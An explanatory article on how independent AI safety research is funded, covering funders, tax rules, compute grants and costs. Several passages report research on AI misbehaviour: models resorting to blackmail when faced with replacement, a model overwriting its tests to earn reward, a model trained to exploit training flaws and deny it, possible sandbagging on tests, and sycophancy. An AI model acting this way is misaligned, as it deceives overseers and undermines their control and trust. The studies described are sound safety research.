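# Funding Independent AI Safety Research: Compute Grants, Retroactive Payment and Pooled Donations

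## Who independent AI safety researchers are and why paying them is difficult

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Some researchers do technical work, such as looking inside models to learn how they reach their answers or testing them for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy questions, such as how governments might inspect AI companies.

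Much AI safety research happens in universities, government institutes, specialised nonprofits and the companies that build the most advanced models, all of which pay salaries. Independent researchers do this work without a standing salary from any of them. Some are scientists moving from another field, some have just finished a training programme, and some have an idea that no employer has taken up. Nobody seems to have a good count of them. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended an older estimate to put the whole field at about 1,400 full-time people. An employee of the field's largest foundation replied that this was probably too low, but neither gave a separate figure for independents.

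Independent researchers mostly need money for rent and food, then for compute (the processing needed to train, run or study AI models, bought as processor time or as model access), and sometimes for travel to conferences or collaborators. In *Career transition into AI control after postdoc*, a public proposal on the funding platform Manifund, an experienced machine-learning researcher who already owned a server asked for $15,520 to cover six months. The main items were $1,800 a month for living costs and $500 a month for compute. Other projects need far more. When OpenAI announced a contribution to outside research, it argued that work depending on the most advanced models and a lot of compute is often hard for independent researchers to explore. OpenAI has an interest in that argument because it runs a laboratory that has both, but $500 a month does not buy much of either.

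### How much money there is, and who can ask for it

The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of the field's funders.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | No |
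| Macroscopic | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Yes |

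The column adds up to about $1.85 billion. The 2025 total for the same funders was roughly $566 million, with nothing recorded for Astralis or GTR, so the money has about tripled in a year. Very little of it is open to applicants the funders don't already know. The five largest givers account for 89 per cent of the total, and they mostly find organisations themselves. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, usually identifies grants through its own staff's research, but it also runs some open calls, including one for people founding new safety organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work.

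The six funders that do take general applications expect to give about $142 million in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which each gather the judgements of several part-time assessors, account for most of that. The other four most clearly cater to individuals and new projects. They are BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026; GTR, a German foundation's programme; Manifund itself; and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund when that closed in August 2026. These four together expect to give $33 million, less than 2 per cent of the overall total.

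Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had published 75 grants for 2026, averaging about $3.2 million, while BlueDot's quickest programme had made 1,181 grants averaging just under $3,000. When Astralis and Macroscopic did invite proposals, they expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Some newer funds exclude independent researchers by rule. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 that pays only researchers' institutions.

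These totals can count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, which BlueDot can then grant onward. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.77 million through Manifund by 1 November, when the platform's total for the year was about $7 million. Joint programmes can also cause double counting. The Alignment Project, a £27 million pool run by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), includes contributions from both Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

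Several entries are also informed guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers animal welfare and other causes besides AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of recipients for its AI safety money by November. Coefficient Giving's published 2026 grants from the two relevant funds came to only about $287 million, but its public database leaves out some very large awards, including one of $160 million.

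More money may be coming. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a good part of the eventual donations will go to causes such as global health. Even a small fraction for AI safety would be large compared with the amounts in the table above, and the same few people who decide on grants would have to allocate it.

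### What it costs to check a small request

An evaluator, usually called a "grantmaker" at foundations, assesses applications and recommends sums to funders. Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, expected a new evaluator there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when the foundation hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

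Much of the work of evaluating a grant is the same whether the sum is large or small. Someone has to read the plan, decide whether the question is worth asking, look at the applicant's earlier work, perhaps call a reference, check for conflicts of interest, draw up an agreement and send the money. An unknown individual may well take longer to assess than an established organisation, which has accounts and past grants to consult.

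Suppose, using invented but plausible hours, that an evaluator works 1,800 hours a year and spends 60 of them on each $1 million application. The evaluator can make 30 grants a year, worth $30 million, which is in line with Muehlhauser's lower figure. If a $10,000 request takes 10 hours, the same evaluator can make 180 grants a year, worth $1.8 million. Giving away the full $30 million in $10,000 grants would take 3,000 grants and about 17 evaluators. At $100 per hour of staff time, evaluation costs the equivalent of 10 per cent of the small grant and 0.6 per cent of the large one. The large grants move about $16,700 per hour of evaluation. To match that rate, the evaluator would have to decide a $10,000 request in 36 minutes; otherwise, the small grant has to do much more good per dollar.

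Reviewing rejected applications also adds to the time spent per grant. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative hosted by Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. If its reviewers had spent half an hour on each rejected application, that would have added about eight hours of work for every grant they made.

The ten hours are an assumption, however, and some funders spend much less. Manifund estimates that BlueDot devotes the equivalent of one full-time post to grants. If so, BlueDot's roughly 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026 took little more than an hour each, even counting the time spent on refused applications. That estimate is rough, and BlueDot presumably knows some applicants from its own courses. Still, the time a small grant takes depends heavily on how sure the funder wants to be. Most of BlueDot's grants are too recent to show how much it loses by checking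 lightly.

The replies to Muehlhauser showed the same disagreement. One commenter, who had worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said that these evaluators investigate projects for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars using common sense. If that works, the commenter argued, Coefficient Giving could do it too. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want other donors, some could use more money only in ways that fall below his foundation's standard, and others are waiting in the queue. He added that his staff now spend much of their time finding founders for projects that do not yet exist, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. According to another reply, independent researchers' grants are often short, so evaluators spend more time per year of research funded.

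Large funders have responded by restricting who can apply. Coefficient Giving closed one open call so its staff could search for founders. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that regrants $12 million from Open Philanthropy, says on its *Grantmaking* page that its limited capacity to evaluate means it can consider only researchers nominated by established experts. Both choices make sense as uses of staff time, but they can miss useful projects. Neuronpedia, a tool for examining the inner workings of models, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund, and according to Manifund both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it.

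### The legal route to an individual

Even a donor who is sure which researcher to fund may be unable to pay them with charitable money. The rules described here are American; other countries have their own.

Anyone may give their own money to a researcher, but gifts to individuals are not tax-deductible in the United States. *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, from the American tax agency (the IRS), states that only qualified organisations can receive deductible gifts. Giving the money to a charity and naming the researcher as the recipient does not make it deductible. An older edition of the IRS's *Publication 17* ruled out deductions for gifts to a qualified organisation for the benefit of one specific person.

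A second obstacle is that many donors have already put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity owns and controls but keeps separately in the donor's name. The donor advises on where the money should go. Under the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) provisions, any payment from the account to a natural person is a "taxable distribution". The charity owes 20 per cent of the payment, and a manager who knowingly approved it owes another 5 per cent, up to $10,000. If a donor-advised fund had directly paid the $15,520 request described earlier, the charity would have owed $3,104 and such a manager $776. A narrow exception covers travel and study grants that a committee awards by an objective procedure, provided the charity appoints the committee and donors do not control it. In practice, the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* guidance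 treats payments to individuals as prohibited. The Treasury proposed more detailed regulations in November 2023 but had not finalized them as of May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026).

Payments from these accounts to public charities are exempt from the tax, so donors can avoid it by giving through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and passes on donations for a person or project without charitable status. The donor recommends a grant from the account to the sponsor. The sponsor accepts it, signs an agreement with the researcher about what the money is for, and pays the researcher. Researchers can look for a sponsor themselves, which is slow, or go through an organisation that already acts as one. Manifund acts as a sponsor for donors who use its platform. The nonprofit Meridian does the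 same for participants in the *AI Safety Research Accelerator* programme, who then need no university or nonprofit affiliation. The paperwork is tedious enough to be worth handing over. After the blogger Scott Alexander ran a first round of grants in 2021, he concluded that "sending money is terrible" and had Manifund handle the payouts in later rounds.

Private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, face different rules. They may give individuals grants for travel, study or similar purposes, but the IRS must first approve their procedure for awarding them. The foundation has to show that it selects people objectively, that the procedure is likely to result in grantees doing the work, and that it will check afterwards whether they kept to the terms. One approval covers later programmes run the same way, so the requirement is mainly a burden for foundations that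 want to make only a few such grants.

A foundation can avoid that process by funding another organisation that pays researchers, but then it cannot choose who is paid. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation may not earmark the money for a named individual or have any agreement, written or spoken, that lets it get a particular person selected. So a foundation may find it easier to fund a programme that supports twenty researchers than to fund one particular researcher.

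### Three choices for anyone who wants to pay

The first choice is between cash and compute. A compute grant may provide processor time, hardware access, cash reserved for either, or API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's model through its programming interface. It can make possible an experiment that no individual could afford, but it does not cover rent. In the budget above, compute was $500 of the $2,300 the applicant needed each month, and the rest was for living expenses.

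Funding arrangements also differ in timing. A prospective grant is promised before the work, based on a plan. Most of the grants described so far are prospective. The researcher can live on the money while working, and the funder bears the loss if the project fails. Retroactive payment comes after the work, based on what it produced. The evaluator can then judge a finished paper or tool, which may be easier than judging a plan, but the researcher needs another way to pay rent while working and may never be paid. Some arrangements fall between the two. Manifund gives the example of a $10,000 agreement to buy three long essays, in which the buyer sets the price for a definite product beforehand. Under a 1977 US tax ruling, a private foundation may also make unrestricted grants mainly in recognition of past achievement without incurring the tax on improper spending.

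The decision to fund a project can rest with the donor, a foundation's staff, a committee, or a regrantor, meaning a person who grants other people's donations on their own judgement. Several evaluators can also score the same projects separately and use a formula to combine their scores. The choice of evaluator affects how much work a small grant takes, because someone who already knows a researcher's work can skip most of the ten hours in the example. This helps researchers whom somebody with a budget already knows, but a newcomer with an equally good plan still has to find an evaluator willing to read it.

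## What a compute grant provides and on what terms

A researcher who mainly needs compute has more potential donors, because companies that sell computing can give away their own product even if they would never fund living expenses. The researcher may get money, credit for one company's service, a budget attached to a fellowship or research grant, or time on machines that someone else maintains. The form affects how long the researcher waits, which models the compute can run and how much say the donor keeps over the work.

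### Cash for compute

BlueDot's early grants covered little besides compute. BlueDot offered them to people taking its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a course built around a small research project. An applicant needed an idea, some first experiments and a rough estimate of what they would cost. Most people could fill in the form in under 15 minutes, and BlueDot typically answered within five working days. It expected to approve $50 to $100 for a proof of concept, and up to $500 on a second application if the early results looked promising. The money could pay for API use, rented processors, paywalled papers or hosting for a tool. BlueDot would not pay for the researcher's time, a laptop or most general software subscriptions.

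BlueDot reimbursed researchers for items it had approved in writing, so they had to spend the money first and then claim it back. This kept BlueDot's risk very low, since it paid only for things researchers had bought, and an idea that failed at the first stage usually cost it $100 or less. The arrangement is harder on researchers without savings, and few people could advance $10,000 this way.

BlueDot later counted 77 grants worth a little over $50,000, an average of roughly $650. Most paid for compute and API credits for people testing models, training small ones or repeating published safety research. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and opened the programme to other kinds of work, partly because it judged that some of its best grants had little to do with compute. Applicants still had to show work in progress and name the cost that was holding it up.

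By late November 2026 the limit had risen again, to $20,000, and BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* covered living costs, travel and events as well as compute. The form still takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. People outside BlueDot's community may apply, but members have a better chance. BlueDot pays a lump sum once the recipient has filed a claim and passed any checks. Recipients must spend the money as agreed and get written permission for any material change. They must also send a short report within 60 days of finishing, but need not publish. BlueDot forbids party-political uses and cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia.

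BlueDot put the programme's total at that point at $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, or about $3,200 each. On 1 November Manifund had counted $9.15 million across 1,276 BlueDot grants. The most likely explanation for the higher total is that Manifund also included BlueDot's career-transition grants, which can reach $200,000 each. Neither total shows how much was spent on compute. Recipients can now also ask for living costs, so the larger average doesn't mean experiments have become five times as expensive.

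### Credits on one company's service

The company adds credits to the researcher's account, and every job draws them down at the company's listed price.

In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, a service for training existing models further. The grants support safety research on open-weight models, which are models whose underlying numbers anyone can download and alter. Thinking Machines had recently released two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company suggests several topics but wants to hear from anyone whose safety project would move faster with more credits.

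One suggested experiment concerns computer security, where the skills a model uses to find and repair a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it. The researcher would train a model on mainly defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, and then measure how much it improved at both defence and attack. If defence improved more, the researcher would then check whether the difference was real, because the model might be holding back its attacking skills during the test, or a determined attacker might bring them out with a little more training. Another suggested experiment is to filter dangerous material out of training data and see what a model can still learn from the rest. Both projects need repeated training runs, so grant credit that only buys answers from a finished model would be of limited use.

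OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is much smaller and mostly suits projects that query existing models. It gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models. OpenAI especially wants to support early-stage researchers with little money or institutional backing, provided they live in a country where it offers its API. The program's topics include alignment, misuse, fairness and how models work internally.

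OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits can take four weeks to arrive after a decision. Someone who just misses a review could wait about four months for $1,000 in credits, whereas BlueDot decides on up to $20,000 in cash in about five days. The credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI will not extend or renew them. A year is long enough to spend $1,000 on most projects, but too short for a researcher who wants to repeat a test on each new model over several years. OpenAI also tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply.

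### Compute as part of a fellowship or research grant

Fellowships can add a stipend to cover rent. Separately from their stipend, Anthropic gives people on its Fellows Program about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over the programme's four months. The monthly sum is 30 times what the Manifund applicant mentioned earlier had budgeted for compute.

Anthropic accepts fellowship applications all year, with a cut-off date for each group, such as 18 October for the January 2027 group. Applicants do not need a doctorate, earlier work in machine learning or published papers. Each fellow picks a project proposed by the company's researchers and develops it with them, aiming for a public result such as a paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship.

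In April, OpenAI (2026) invited applications for a similar pilot, a Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and includes a monthly stipend, compute support and mentors from the company. The deadline was 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July, so even someone who applied on the last day could wait nearly 12 weeks. Fellows can work remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley, California. OpenAI expects a substantial result by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models). It gives fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems, so they can test how its closed models behave but cannot examine the models' weights or observe their training.

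The Alignment Project, UK AISI's funding pool, awards much larger sums, from £50,000 to £1 million per project, but requires more paperwork. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists cloud computing and API credits as further support the fund can offer, and staff agree on the mix of cash and compute with each successful applicant.

Someone working alone would need a host organisation to apply to the fund. UK AISI's *How to apply* invites universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to confirm that the named organisation is an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a commercial entity, and to supply its registration number. The grant can't be used to create a host, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes registration fees, legal fees and the other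 costs of setting up a new entity.

The 2025 round began with a short proposal: up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI planned to screen these in a week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an assigned expert, who did not sit on the final panel. UK AISI planned to decide eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The three awards it chose to describe went to a nonprofit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, a team led by professors at Yale and MIT, and a team led by Stanford faculty.

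The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, contractors, cloud computing, software licences and equipment. A host can add 20 per cent of its labour costs for overheads without further documents. It cannot include a reserve for unexpected expenses, which is awkward for research whose compute bill may be hard to predict.

UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the project has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. An equal split of the £27 million among the 60 projects would give each £450,000. The cost guidance expects projects to last four to six months, so even over six months the host of an average project would have to cover about £75,000 a month before being reimbursed. A university can do that more easily than a new nonprofit with two employees. UK AISI does not negotiate its funding agreement, and it checks each project's final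 report against the promised results.

When UK AISI announced the first awards, it said that another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, however, applications were closed and it thought a similar programme that year unlikely, although it expected to run more grants for academics.

### Access to shared hardware

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers money, office space and private local compute through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which are shared sites in San Francisco and Berlin. Individuals can apply for any combination, but the institute grants requests for money alone only in exceptional cases, because it wants people who will work at a site regularly or visit for concentrated periods. Grants are usually $30,000 to $100,000. The latest round closed on 31 October 2026, and reviews are expected to take about three months.

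Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool. A researcher who wants AI agents to run thousands of experiments would fit well, while someone developing a theory with pen and paper probably would not. Recipients must release their code, data and other outputs as open source. They send regular progress updates and can spend up to 10 per cent of direct research costs on overheads. The open-source rule lets other people check and reuse the work, but it suits some safety research badly because, for example, a method for removing a model's safeguards may be worth studying but dangerous to publish in working form.

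The Foresight Institute prefers local machines because it thinks renting leaves researchers exposed. It points out that five companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. A researcher who depends on them may have to send sensitive data to an outside company, pay much more as demand rises, or lose access if the provider or a government prefers to use the machines for something else. These worries are reasonable, but somebody has to buy, power, secure and repair local hardware, which loses value while it sits idle. The institute suggests selling unused computing time to reduce the cost.

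The chip company NVIDIA has promised far more compute. On 14 October 2026 it announced a donation "valued at $250 million" for British research into the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It will provide $50 million of compute a year for five years. Most is for the wider British research community, and part will go to Imperial College London and to two laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, but wants a leading role in testing AI systems built elsewhere.

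Researchers could not yet use the promised donation. NVIDIA plans to pay existing partners among British cloud companies to provide the computing, but it had not yet chosen the providers, settled the technical design or agreed the commercial terms. It also gave no way to apply. Independent researchers may eventually benefit from the share for the wider community, if whoever allocates the computing time accepts people without an institution.

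### What a dollar of credits is worth

Compute credits with a face value of $50,000 can cost the provider much less than that, and can also be worth less to the researcher. Suppose the provider spends 40 cents to supply compute that it sells for $1, and the researcher uses 80 per cent of the credits before they expire. The researcher has used compute with a list price of $40,000, which cost the provider $16,000 to supply. If a competitor sells the same compute for a quarter less, the researcher could have bought it for $30,000, so that is what the credits were worth to them.

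Those figures are invented. The provider's real cost depends on how busy it is, even if the advertised value of the credits stays the same. It may pay little more than the electricity if its machines would otherwise be idle, but the cost comes close to the list price when paying customers are waiting, because every free hour then displaces a sale.

Credits can still be a good gift. In the example, $16,000 in cash would have bought only about half as much computing from the cheaper competitor, so a researcher with a large training experiment is better off with the credits if the company would not have given more cash than that. But a researcher who needed only $5,000 of compute would rather have the cash, because the remaining $11,000 would cover about six months of living costs at the $1,800 a month that the applicant on Manifund budgeted. A $50,000 credit balance on a suitable service would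 have covered that applicant's $500 monthly compute bill for more than eight years, but the applicant could not have used it to pay rent.

Credits also make it harder to change direction. A researcher with cash can rent processors from one company this month and buy access to another company's new model the next, but one with Tinker credits has to bring the project to Tinker, which may mean rewriting code and learning a new system. Open weights reduce the dependence on one company, because other people can run the same starting model on their own machines. To repeat an experiment on a closed model, they have to buy access from the same company, and can do so only while it still offers that model.

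Expiry dates matter most for projects that run late. Under OpenAI's rules, a researcher who falls ill or spends ten months preparing data could lose whatever remains of the $1,000. Cash grants have deadlines too, but the funder can agree to a change, as BlueDot's terms allow. Credits have one advantage for the giver, which is that they are hard to spend on anything but compute, so a company needs to know less about the applicant than a funder who sends cash does.

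Adding credits to cash in one total can exaggerate how much support a field receives. NVIDIA has not yet agreed terms with the cloud companies, so nobody can convert its $250 million into hours of processor time. Some of the money may also return to NVIDIA if those companies buy more of its chips to meet the demand. Mercor's $5 million safety fund is also hard to value. It can pay for API use and researchers' hours, but according to Manifund it also covers the time of experts from Mercor's own platform, so the fund's cost to Mercor depends on how Mercor prices that time.

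### Whether company support leaves researchers independent

Anyone who studies a closed model has to accept its owner's conditions, whoever pays for the access. OpenAI holds safety researchers to the same usage policies as its other customers, which can hinder ordinary safety work. To find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a researcher has to send it some, and this can look like misuse. OpenAI tells researchers who have been mistakenly warned or cut off to appeal through its help centre. OpenAI therefore decides whether a test of its own model broke the rules, and the experiment may have to stop until it has decided.

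A researcher with a cash grant from a charity still faces that problem but can move the project to another company's model. That isn't possible if the whole budget is credit with the first company.

Companies can also influence which questions researchers ask. Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that its staff propose, on subjects that fit the company's research priorities. More than 35 per cent of past fellows later joined Anthropic full time. Experienced staff may know which problems most need attention, and many fellows presumably applied because they wanted such a job. But a project that would embarrass the company is less likely to be on the list, and a fellow who hopes to work there has a reason not to look for one.

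Company support has not stopped fellows from publishing some unwelcome results. In one project, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over their goals, models from several laboratories resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. This is useful evidence about fellows' freedom to report what models do. Criticising how a company trains, sells or releases its models would be a harder test of that freedom, but fellows mostly do experiments that don't raise those subjects.

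A pooled fund makes the link between a corporate donor and the researcher less direct. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total. Business Today quotes the company as saying that its money does not "create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process". OpenAI also argued that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, including work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped improving.

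The dates make the assurance fairly believable for the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and UK AISI planned to decide by 19 November. OpenAI announced its contribution on 19 February 2026 and said it would pay for more of the projects that had already passed vetting. At the average award of £450,000, its money would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. If UK AISI ranked the proposals first and then funded as many as it could afford, OpenAI's contribution allowed it to fund more proposals without changing their ranking.

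OpenAI's assurance, however, covers only its own contribution. The application terms published by UK AISI let each funder review and score proposals by its own criteria, which gave company funders a legitimate way to influence the choice. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were already among the backers when the round opened. The rule does not show that either company steered money towards work it liked, and expert reviewers and a moderation board also assessed the proposals.

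Even a completely separate selection panel can choose only among the proposals it receives. Applicants can read the list of backers, and some may, without being told to, avoid a subject they expect a backer to dislike or choose one that could lead to a job. This is very hard to measure because there is no record of the proposals people decided not to write.

Some other funders guard against financial ties more strictly. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving and its main donors' foundation invest in AI companies, by default they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants do not depend on the fortunes of companies the policy would affect. These rules rest on the view that a financial interest can matter even when nobody interferes with a particular grant, though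 they were not replies to OpenAI. Strict rules also leave less money to give. Without OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project might have had to turn away about a dozen proposals that its reviewers considered worth funding.

Running open-weight models on their own or a nonprofit's machines, as the Foresight Institute recommends, frees researchers from the most direct forms of dependence on a company, which could otherwise suspend their account or withdraw the model partway through a project. But researchers cannot use this approach to answer questions about closed models, including some of the most important safety questions. They can sometimes do most of the work on an open model, then use a few credits to check whether the result also holds for a closed one. If the company then cuts off access, they lose the comparison but still have the main experiment.

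## How much compute a project needs and what the money has produced

Applicants for compute have to say how much they need. The cost depends on whether they will rent processors to train an open model or pay a company to query a closed one. In both cases, the arithmetic is easy, but the number of attempts the work will take is hard to estimate.

### Working out the budget

For rented processors, the usual estimate is:

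number of processors × hours per run × number of runs × hourly price, plus an allowance for failed runs

Aria Wong's study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task its trainers intended, gives a realistic example of how much compute a project needs. Wong did the work during MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. She trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for solving programming problems, but left a loophole that let the model replace the tests that checked its code. The project's write-up, *Steering RL Training*, puts an ordinary training run at about three hours on four H200s, high-end NVIDIA chips.

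Suppose an applicant wants to compare four remedies for this cheating with no remedy, and to train each version three times. That makes 15 runs, or 4 × 3 × 15 = 180 processor-hours. In late November 2026 Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the H200 at $5.29 an hour, so the runs would cost $952, or $1,190 with a quarter added for failures. The company's cheaper Community Cloud, at $3.59 an hour, would lower that total to about $808. Runpod also rents out spare machines at a discount but may take them back when demand rises, according to its *Rent a cloud GPU*. Anyone who uses those has to save progress often or allow for more lost runs.

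A quarter is probably too small an allowance for pilots and dead ends in new research. Wong's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists $7,025 of processor rental. Her more expensive runs, which needed a fifth processor, cost about $60 each. At that price she could have paid for 117 runs, enough to train 39 versions three times each. The paper seems to compare fewer versions than that, so some of the money probably went on pilots and dead ends.

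The repeat runs were worth their cost. In one test, Wong used a second model as a judge to spot cheating answers and dropped those answers from training. Two of the three runs still ended in cheating. A researcher who could afford only one run would have had a one in three chance of reporting that the method worked.

For API work, the estimate is:

prompts × tokens per prompt × price per token × repetitions

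Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Companies charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so an applicant calculates the two costs separately. A test might have 2,000 questions, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and be run five times because a model's answers vary. It would use 10 million tokens of input and 5 million of output. LMMarketCap's *Anthropic API Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for work that can wait for batch processing, so the test would cost $10 + $25 = $35. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $1.75. Claude Opus 5, at the batch rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, would cost $87.50. An applicant who wants to use the expensive model can save money by finding bugs on the cheap one first, then running the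 full test once.

API bills grow much faster when one model checks another throughout its training. Each of Wong's runs had 200 steps with 256 answers per step, so the model acting as judge read 51,200 answers. If she did six runs with the judge, three for each of the two ways she used it, her $884 API bill works out at about 0.3 cents per answer. To keep the cost that low, she used Claude Haiku 4.5 without letting it reason first, and asked it only once about each answer. During training it recognised cheating correctly only about half the time. According to the write-up, this was partly due to the budget, and a more expensive judge would probably do better.

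Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of that, so the same checking would now cost roughly $90. Processor rents, however, have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that machines for immediate hire had sold out. A budget copied from last year's paper can therefore be too high or too low.

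### Two small grants

Wong ran her experiments in November and December 2025, before she could use the compute budget that MATS gives its participants. Her bill came to $7,909. Neel Nanda, who had mentored her and had a regranting budget on Manifund, paid all of it in March 2026.

Without any remedy, Wong's model cheated on about 79 per cent of test problems. When she penalised every cheating answer, using a monitor that was always right, the rate fell to about zero and the model still learned to program. Real monitors make mistakes, so she also tried a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. It was right only 80 per cent of the time during training, yet none of the runs that used it to set penalties ended in cheating. An artificial monitor with 90 per cent accuracy did worse, letting through 15 per cent on average. Wong suggests that the probe may pick up signs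 that come before the cheating, but she did not establish this.

Other people have used the work. One commenter on the grant page wrote that the code replicates and speeds up research. Two later conference papers train the same small model with the same kind of loophole: *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (ICML 2026).

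Florian Dietz raised less than half as much, and he raised it before starting the work. In May 2025 two regrantors gave him $3,000, including $2,000 from the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. His Manifund proposal, *Split Personality Training*, was to give a model a second personality that would switch on after each answer and report anything wrong with it. He wanted the money for API calls and, if possible, living costs, but he didn't raise enough for both. Dietz wrote that he could now afford the API calls but would have to do the work in his free time, and couldn't predict when he would have results.

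The results took about nine months. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a copy of a model that Anthropic had designed to exploit invented flaws in its training and then deny doing so. The second personality distinguished clean answers from cheating ones with 96 per cent accuracy. Dietz's final report compares this with a baseline of 0 per cent, the rate at which the model confessed without the method. This comparison is flattering, because the model's training had taught it never to confess. An ordinary model that read the same answers reached 72 per cent, and guessing would give 50, so the improvement is still large. ICML accepted the paper.

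According to Manifund's page for that final report, most of the money went on API credits for generating training data. The team kept 28,321 examples, so even if it had spent the whole $3,000 on them, each cost less than 11 cents. The full project cost more than $3,000, because somebody else paid for the time of the eight people who wrote the paper, some of them at universities. At the end of the project, Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their largest model only once because of the expense.

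### The Perez grants of 2023

In the best-documented large case, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was supervising four projects outside the company. According to the proposal on Manifund, 11 full-time collaborators led the projects, eight from MATS (then called SERI MATS) and three from Oxford, University College London and New York University. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, would administer the money.

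One project looked for harm caused by training models on human approval, especially sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Another tested whether people judge answers better after reading a debate between two models. A third tried to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. The last set out to produce reward hacking so that researchers could study it. The proposal described compute as a bottleneck most clearly for the reasoning project. To test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, researchers insert a mistake at one point, have the model regenerate everything after it, and check whether the final answer changes. They then repeat this at many other points.

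Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000. He wrote that Perez, who was badly short of compute and API credits, had contacted him "a couple days ago", and that helping quickly seemed valuable. Aschenbrenner relied heavily on his opinion of Perez. He thought the MATS participants were probably quite junior and that much of the benefit might be what they learned. He expected the money to last about two months and was trying to get more credits from OpenAI before committing more of his own budget.

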